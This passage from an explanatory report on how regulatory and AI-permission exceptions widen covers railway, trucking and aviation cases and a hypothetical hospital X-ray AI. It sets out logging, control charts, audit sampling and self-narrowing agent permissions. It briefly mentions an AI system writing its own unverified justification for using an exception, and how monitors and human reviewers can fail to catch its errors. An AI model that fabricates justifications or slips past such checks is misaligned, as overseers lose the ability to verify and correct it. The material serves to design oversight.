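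The waiver itself has produced little evidence so far. CSX, another freight railway, planned to begin in July 2026 on more than 3,000 miles of route. Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August on its line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, which had two derailments in the following three months. But the company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections there, so fewer inspections can't have caused the derailments. For the same reason, a good record on that line would not support cutting inspections, and the FRA has said it will not accept such data as evidence.

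The FRA plans to decide after the first year whether to allow further cuts. An amendment published by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee would instead forbid waivers for any inspection method that fails to detect every recognised defect. Read literally, the amendment would rule out almost any new method, including one that inspectors used alongside their own checks.

### Truck drivers' hours in the pandemic

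US truck drivers normally may not drive after the 14th hour of a shift, or once they have worked 60 hours in seven days or 70 in eight. On 13 March 2020, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration suspended these limits for drivers carrying medical supplies, food to restock emptied shops and other relief goods. The suspension was due to last about a month. The agency renewed it more than ten times, changing the list of goods as shortages shifted, and let it lapse in mid-October 2022, after 31 months.

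Every renewal had an end date, but that alone did not keep the exception short. The agency decided on each renewal itself, and for the first year and a half it did not require companies to report whether they were using the exception, so it had no good way to tell how many drivers still needed it. It began requiring monthly reports in autumn 2021, but should have done so from the first renewal.

The crash figures don't show whether the suspension did harm. Deaths in crashes involving large trucks changed little in 2020 and then rose by about 17% in 2021, but deaths on all US roads also rose sharply that year, and most trucks were not carrying relief goods. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare crashes per mile for drivers beyond the normal limits with those for similar drivers within them. The case for the suspension was strong in March 2020, when shops and hospitals were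 running short of supplies, but much harder to judge two years later.

In 2023 the agency shortened the automatic relief that follows a regional emergency from 30 days to 14. Land Line's *Railroads receive HOS exemption for ‘unplanned events’* describes a much narrower exemption that the agency granted railways for drivers who respond to incidents on main tracks. These drivers may extend the 14-hour limit to 17 hours and the weekly limit by six hours, but still may not drive for more than 11 hours. Companies must record each use and report any crash within five business days. The agency reasoned that the exemption would be safe "when used occasionally", but the published conditions do not limit how often a company may use it.

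### Which limits held

The aircraft and reactor deadlines worked best as limits because the exception ended unless somebody acted. A missed deadline grounded the aircraft or shut down the reactor, so the company had a reason to finish the repair. The truckers' suspension also ended unless the agency renewed it, but renewing it was easy, and the agency risked being blamed for empty shelves if it let the suspension lapse. The difference seems to be who has to justify more time, and to whom. An airline can approve one extension of a category C repair but must then ask the FAA, which does not lose money while the aircraft is on the ground.

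Deadlines limited how long each exception could last, but not how many there could be or how much time regulators allowed. American Airlines' postponed repairs multiplied because the rule set no maximum number, and nuclear notices became rarer partly because the NRC allowed more time in the first place. ETOPS had better protection against such loosening because the FAA tied each longer diversion to a rate that it could keep checking. The rail waiver uses the same design but counts only the defects that sensors can find. These five cases differ in too many other ways to prove which feature mattered most.

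An AI system's errors are often harder to count than engine shutdowns, which pilots always notice. For example, a patient may never learn that an AI system should have refused to renew a prescription.

Frequent model changes make the problem worse. An engine type stays in service for decades, so the FAA can apply 250,000 hours of experience to the engines still flying. To show with 95% confidence that Doctronic's system made fewer than 0.05 serious mistakes per 1,000 renewals, Utah would need about 60,000 renewals without a serious mistake. At 1,000 renewals a month, that would take five years, and the company would probably have replaced the underlying model several times by then.

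These sectors also have regulators who can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor, though they sometimes lack staff. A developer who writes a permanent allow rule for a coding agent doesn't need anyone's approval to keep it. The night-scan hospital could still copy the category C rule without waiting for a regulator. The medical director could set a time limit on the exception and extend it once herself. For any further extension, she would have to ask someone who is not responsible for the hospital's budget or rota.

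## How to measure widening and decide whether evidence supports it

A time limit forces the medical director of the night-scan hospital to decide about the exception again. To have evidence for that decision, she also needs a log of how staff used the exception and what happened to the patients.

### What to log

| What the hospital logs | Where the entry should come from | What the director can't see without it |
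| --- | --- | --- |
| Every report released without a radiologist's approval, with the time, body part and software version | The reporting system | How often and how broadly staff use the exception |
| The stated trigger | A short list of specific reasons | How staff read the word "available" |
| Whether the trigger was true | The rota, login records and phone records | Releases made while a radiologist was free |
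| The outcome | The noon reread and the patient's later scans | Fractures that the system missed |
| Every report handled under the default rule | The reporting system | The exception rate, and how often radiologists miss fractures themselves |

Hospitals often omit the last row, but 30 releases a week could be 5% of the work or 10%, depending on the total.

The hospital also has to define a "use". *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic's radiology department monitors 17 of its own algorithms. Counting how often an algorithm runs overstates its use, because some results go unread, while counting clicks on "accept" or "reject" understates it, because radiologists can use a result without clicking. The night-scan hospital could count a release as a use once an emergency doctor opens the report, because the report can then affect treatment.

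Stated reasons are poor evidence that a trigger was true. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million drug warnings that staff at two Saudi hospitals had overridden. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them, and the most common choice from the menu was "physician approved override", which does not explain the override. Of the reasons staff typed themselves, 68% were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

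Missing details can also make it impossible to check a use later. VA OIG's *Pharmacy Automated Dispensing Cabinets Need Improved Monitoring for Accountability over High-Risk Medications* (2025), an audit of US veterans' hospitals, looked at high-risk drugs that staff had taken from one type of cabinet using generic information. It estimated that the hospitals could not fully account for 46% of about 23,500 such removals in a year.

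An AI system may also write its own justification, a risk *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes. If the night-scan system itself fills in "no radiologist available", the hospital still has to check the rota, because the entry alone doesn't show that this was true.

### A control chart for the exception rate

Suppose the hospital takes 400 wrist and ankle X-rays a week, day and night, and the director has agreed that about 20 of them, or 5%, may go out under the exception. The weekly rate will vary by chance even if nothing has changed. A *control chart* plots the rate against limits that show how much variation to expect. ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), from an NHS trust in east London, gives the upper limit as

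p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the expected rate and n is the number of cases that week. The square root is the standard deviation, a measure of how far a week's rate typically falls from the expected one. Here it is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. Three of these above 5% make about 8.3%, so 34 or more releases in a week are a signal. If the true rate is still 5% and the cases are independent, chance alone will produce such a week about once in nine years.

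The lower limit is about 1.7%. A week with fewer than seven releases could mean the hospital has found more radiologists, or staff have stopped logging.

A signal justifies an investigation but does not prove that the permission has widened. When Cook and colleagues saw a sudden peak in radiologists' clicks on one algorithm's results, they traced it to a new user who had been clicking on the wrong results.

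In the night-scan hospital the cases aren't independent, because one uncovered night leads to about ten releases. If each night has a two-in-seven chance of being uncovered, about one week in nine will have four or more uncovered nights and so break the limit. The director would do better to chart the number of uncovered nights separately from the releases on covered nights. Covered nights should have hardly any releases, so even a few would suggest that staff are reading "available" loosely.

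The weekly limit is slow to reveal a small rise. If the true rate goes from 5% to 6.5%, only about one week in fifteen will exceed the limit. The director can add a rule that nine weeks in a row above 5% also count as a signal. She can also use a cumulative chart, which adds up each week's excess over the plan. Six extra releases a week are hard to notice, but after ten weeks they total 60. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites earlier work that monitored clinical AI with such charts.

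A slow rise can also go unnoticed if the baseline rises with it. *PCHART Statement*, a manual for the statistics software SAS, explains that the chart's centre line is the average of the recorded data unless the user enters a known rate. Suppose the exception rate rises by one percentage point a year, and every January the hospital resets the line to the previous year's average. The weekly rate would exceed the limit only once or twice a year, and the director could easily blame a busy week. After five years the rate would have doubled from 5% to 10%. If the line had stayed at 5%, more than four-fifths of the weeks at the 10% rate would be signals.

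The Mayo Clinic uses data from earlier years to reset its limits for weekly counts, because the total number of scans changes. That makes sense for checking whether an algorithm is running normally. But the centre line for an exception rate is the amount of use that a person or body authorised, so it should move only when they approve a different amount.

### How much a clean record rules out

The control chart shows how often the hospital uses the exception, but not whether the released reports are safe. Suppose the noon rereads have found no serious miss in n releases. If the system makes serious misses at a rate r, the chance of n clean releases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the hospital would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

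| Releases with no serious miss | Upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence | Time needed at 20 releases a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.2% | About three months |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About a year |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost three years |

Utah's 250-case first stage therefore provides little evidence about rare harms, even if nobody finds a mistake in it. One miss in the 250 releases would weaken the evidence further, raising the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the upper limit to 1.9%.

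*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see "no events" to ask how many patients were studied, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked. If the noon reread finds only half of the serious misses, the upper limit on their rate doubles to 6/n, so 250 clean releases rule out only rates above 2.4%.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* found no harm from a dental treatment, but many of the children had received it several times, so the paper calculated the limit under different assumptions about how alike one child's repeated treatments were. In the night-scan hospital, a wrong setting could spoil a whole night's reports. If the ten reports from each night were all right or all wrong together, 250 releases would count as only 25 independent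 tests, and the limit would be 12%.

Some patient groups will have far less evidence than the total suggests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of 3,000 clean releases were X-rays of children, the limit for children would be 5%.

To use these figures, the director and the hospital's safety committee have to decide what rate they would accept before seeing the results, as the FAA did when it tied longer ocean flights to engine shutdown rates. Otherwise they can always pick a rate that the system has met. They should compare the rate they choose with the rate patients would face without the exception. If tired radiologists miss a serious fracture in 0.5% of night reports, a committee that insists on proof that the system misses no more than 0.1% could keep a better service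 out of use for almost three years.

### Checking whether the triggers were true

At 20 releases a week, staff use the exception about 1,040 times a year. An auditor could check a random sample of 100 against the rota and the phone records, since checking all of them would take too long. If a radiologist was free in 12 of the 100, the best estimate is that 12% of the year's triggers were false, with a 95% range from about 7% to 20%, or roughly 70 to 210 releases. If the auditor found no false triggers, the rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, or about 30 releases.

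A purely random sample may include few cases from the people who use an exception most. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* therefore sampled 300 overridden drug warnings, 200 of them from doctors who overrode warnings especially often. The reviewers did not know any doctor's override rate, so it couldn't influence their judgement.

The auditor then has to correct for the uneven sample. Suppose the frequent users account for 30% of all releases, and 20% of their triggers are false, compared with 5% for everyone else. In a sample drawn two-thirds from the frequent users, 15% of triggers would be false, but the hospital's true rate would be 9.5%.

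False triggers alone don't show what the hospital should change. Paterson and colleagues found that the drug-cabinet overrides they studied were often not for emergencies, and *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* suggests queues and mismatched written procedures as possible causes besides habit. If the auditor finds that night staff released reports because nobody answered the radiologists' phone, a second phone may help more than a warning.

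### When good results do not transfer

A good record supports a wider permission only if the new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose the system misses 0.1% of simple fractures and 2% of complicated ones, and night staff hold back most of the complicated X-rays for a radiologist. If 95% of the fractures in released reports are simple, the overall miss rate is about 0.2%. If the director lets the system release everything, and 40% of all fractures are complicated, the rate rises to almost 0.9% because the system now handles the cases staff used to hold back, even though it is no less accurate on either type of fracture.

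*Making Agents More Consistent* found a similar gap in tests of an AI component that matched each question about a database to a ready-made script. The component made no errors on 1,870 questions that the scripts covered, which put the upper limit on its error rate for such questions at 0.21%, using a slightly stricter formula than the rule of three. But when it had at least 20 scripts to choose from, including one that looked relevant but wasn't, it wrongly accepted 18.8% of the questions that no script could answer. Likewise, a perfect record on wrists doesn't show what the night-scan system would do with a foot X-ray mislabelled as an ankle.

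Software updates can also make evidence out of date. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) is about whether an authorisation is still valid once an agent's model, memory or surrounding software has changed. If the night-scan supplier updates its software every six months, each version will handle about 520 releases. Even a perfect record for one version would only rule out rates above about 0.6%, so the hospital could never use these records to rule out rates above 0.1%. It could instead test each new version on a few thousand stored X-rays with known answers, which the supplier must not have seen. This test would not reveal problems with a new scanner or a new kind of patient.

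Routine monitoring can reveal a bad software update. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hospital in Eindhoven used control charts to monitor software that outlines organs and bones for radiotherapy. Over six months, the hospital compared 3,093 outlines with the versions that clinicians finally approved. After an upgrade, the charts signalled four times that the outlines of the upper arm bone had become worse. Staff noticed the same problem in their daily work, so the case does not show that control charts detect problems better than attentive staff.

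Those charts also depended on clinicians checking every outline and correcting it where they saw a need. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that a hospital loses such data when it lets a system act alone. They suggest sending radiologists a random sample of the X-rays that the system has classified as normal. They expect that waiting for reports of harm would not be enough, because people rarely report problems with medical devices.

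The reviewers' answers can be misleading too. Suppose the system misses 2% of fractures and a radiologist misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of fractures will get past both. But if the radiologist reads "no fracture" first and then overlooks half the fractures the system missed, 1% will get past both, ten times as many. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a person who sees a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. High agreement in the noon rereads could mean that the system is accurate or that the radiologists are following it.

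In Eindhoven, clinicians changed the software's outlines less in routine work than in tests before its introduction. The difference was not statistically significant, and van Acht and colleagues think extra care during the tests is a more likely explanation than too much trust in the software afterwards. Either way, the number of corrections depends on how carefully clinicians check the outlines as well as on how good the software is.

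The night-scan radiologists should therefore write down their own finding before they see the system's report. The hospital can also plant a few X-rays with known fractures among the rereads and count how many the radiologists catch. To find fractures that both the system and the radiologist missed, the hospital would need the patients' later scans.

### Permissions that narrow automatically

So far, the director has to notice a problem and act on it. Several designs from 2026 would narrow a permission automatically.

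In the September proposal, *Making Agents More Consistent*, an agent turns tasks it often repeats into fixed scripts, and people approve each script before it takes over. If a script's results start to differ from those of the slower original method, or the questions change, the work goes back to the original method without needing anyone's approval. If the human reviewers approve changes within seconds, never open the evidence and refuse nothing for three months, the system stops moving to new scripts unattended.

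The researchers tested the scripts but not this automatic return. Their results still show a limit on it, because it can't respond to a mistake that the checks don't detect. In one test a script returned 0 when the right answer was 19. On questions near the edge of what the scripts could handle, the scripts gave 13 wrong answers, and the design's main check could not have detected 11 of them at any setting.

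In June, the same two researchers had described a forerunner in *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026). An agent gains freedom in one skill at a time, with evidence and a person's authorisation, and loses it automatically if people correct its work too often. A low correction rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped checking, so Weber and Taneja recommend planting test cases. Their small pilot, scored by another AI model, did not test the automatic loss of freedom. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for coding agents, which would drop to a lower level of freedom if, for example, a new model did worse on a stored set of tests.

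*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties each permission to the evidence that justified it, so the permission narrows when that evidence no longer applies. An agent approved to trade shares in calm markets would need a person's approval, or face lower limits, during a crash. If the permission narrows while an order is waiting in a queue, the system rejects the order, even though it was allowed when the agent placed it. Shajari tested the design in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, which shows that the software can work as designed but not that it would prevent losses.

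At least one such mechanism is in use. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes AI agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. If the agents fail too often on one kind of fault, they lose some autonomy for that kind only. If failures rise across all kinds, the whole system can go back to suggesting repairs for people to make. Malik, who works on Microsoft's cloud network, reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults by themselves. He doesn't report how often the automatic limits took effect, so their benefit is unknown.

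Shajari's design can also restore or widen a permission when new evidence supports it, but only up to a limit set by whoever authorised the agent. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* argues that good results should never raise that limit. In the night-scan hospital, a clean record could let the system release more wrist reports within the existing clause, but only the medical director could add head scans.

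### The cost of stopping too readily

A permission that narrows at the first sign of a problem will often narrow without good reason. Suppose the hospital would accept a serious miss in 0.1% of releases but not in 2%. It could stop the system after one serious miss in 100 releases, or only after two.

| The system stops after | Chance of stopping within 100 releases if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
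| --- | --- | --- |
| One serious miss | 10% | 87% |
| Two serious misses | 0.5% | 60% |

The stricter rule is much more likely to stop a bad system, but it would also stop an acceptable one about once in a year of 1,040 releases. If each stop lasted four weeks, about 80 patients would have to wait until morning for a report. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm the wait does. For ankles, the stricter rule is probably worth it. For head scans, a needless stop could lead to a death, so the hospital would need a radiologist on call before it could safely use either rule.

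Losing an AI system can slow work considerably. When one of the Mayo Clinic's algorithms failed to outline the arteries of the head and neck, specialists had to do it from scratch, and the median time to a finished result rose from 19 minutes to 44. Frequent false stops might also lead staff to switch the checks off, as coding-agent users did with permission requests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists catching serious failures without interrupting or undoing work too often as an unsolved problem.

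A hospital can reduce these drawbacks by narrowing the permission instead of ending it. After a missed ankle fracture, the system could keep releasing wrist reports and hold ankle reports for the 6 a.m. batch check. Weber and Taneja base their trigger on the rate of corrections over many outputs, so that an agent does not repeatedly lose and regain its freedom because of ordinary variation.

A complete stop also prevents the hospital from collecting the evidence it would need to lift the stop. In one experiment in *Making Agents More Consistent*, an admission test rejected every new version of a component because a version built from only a handful of corrections scored slightly below the existing one. The component never learned anything, and the results looked as if the method itself had failed. The night-scan hospital can avoid this by letting a stopped system keep drafting reports that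 nobody sees until a radiologist has finished their own. These drafts can't hurt a patient, and each one adds a case to the repaired version's record.
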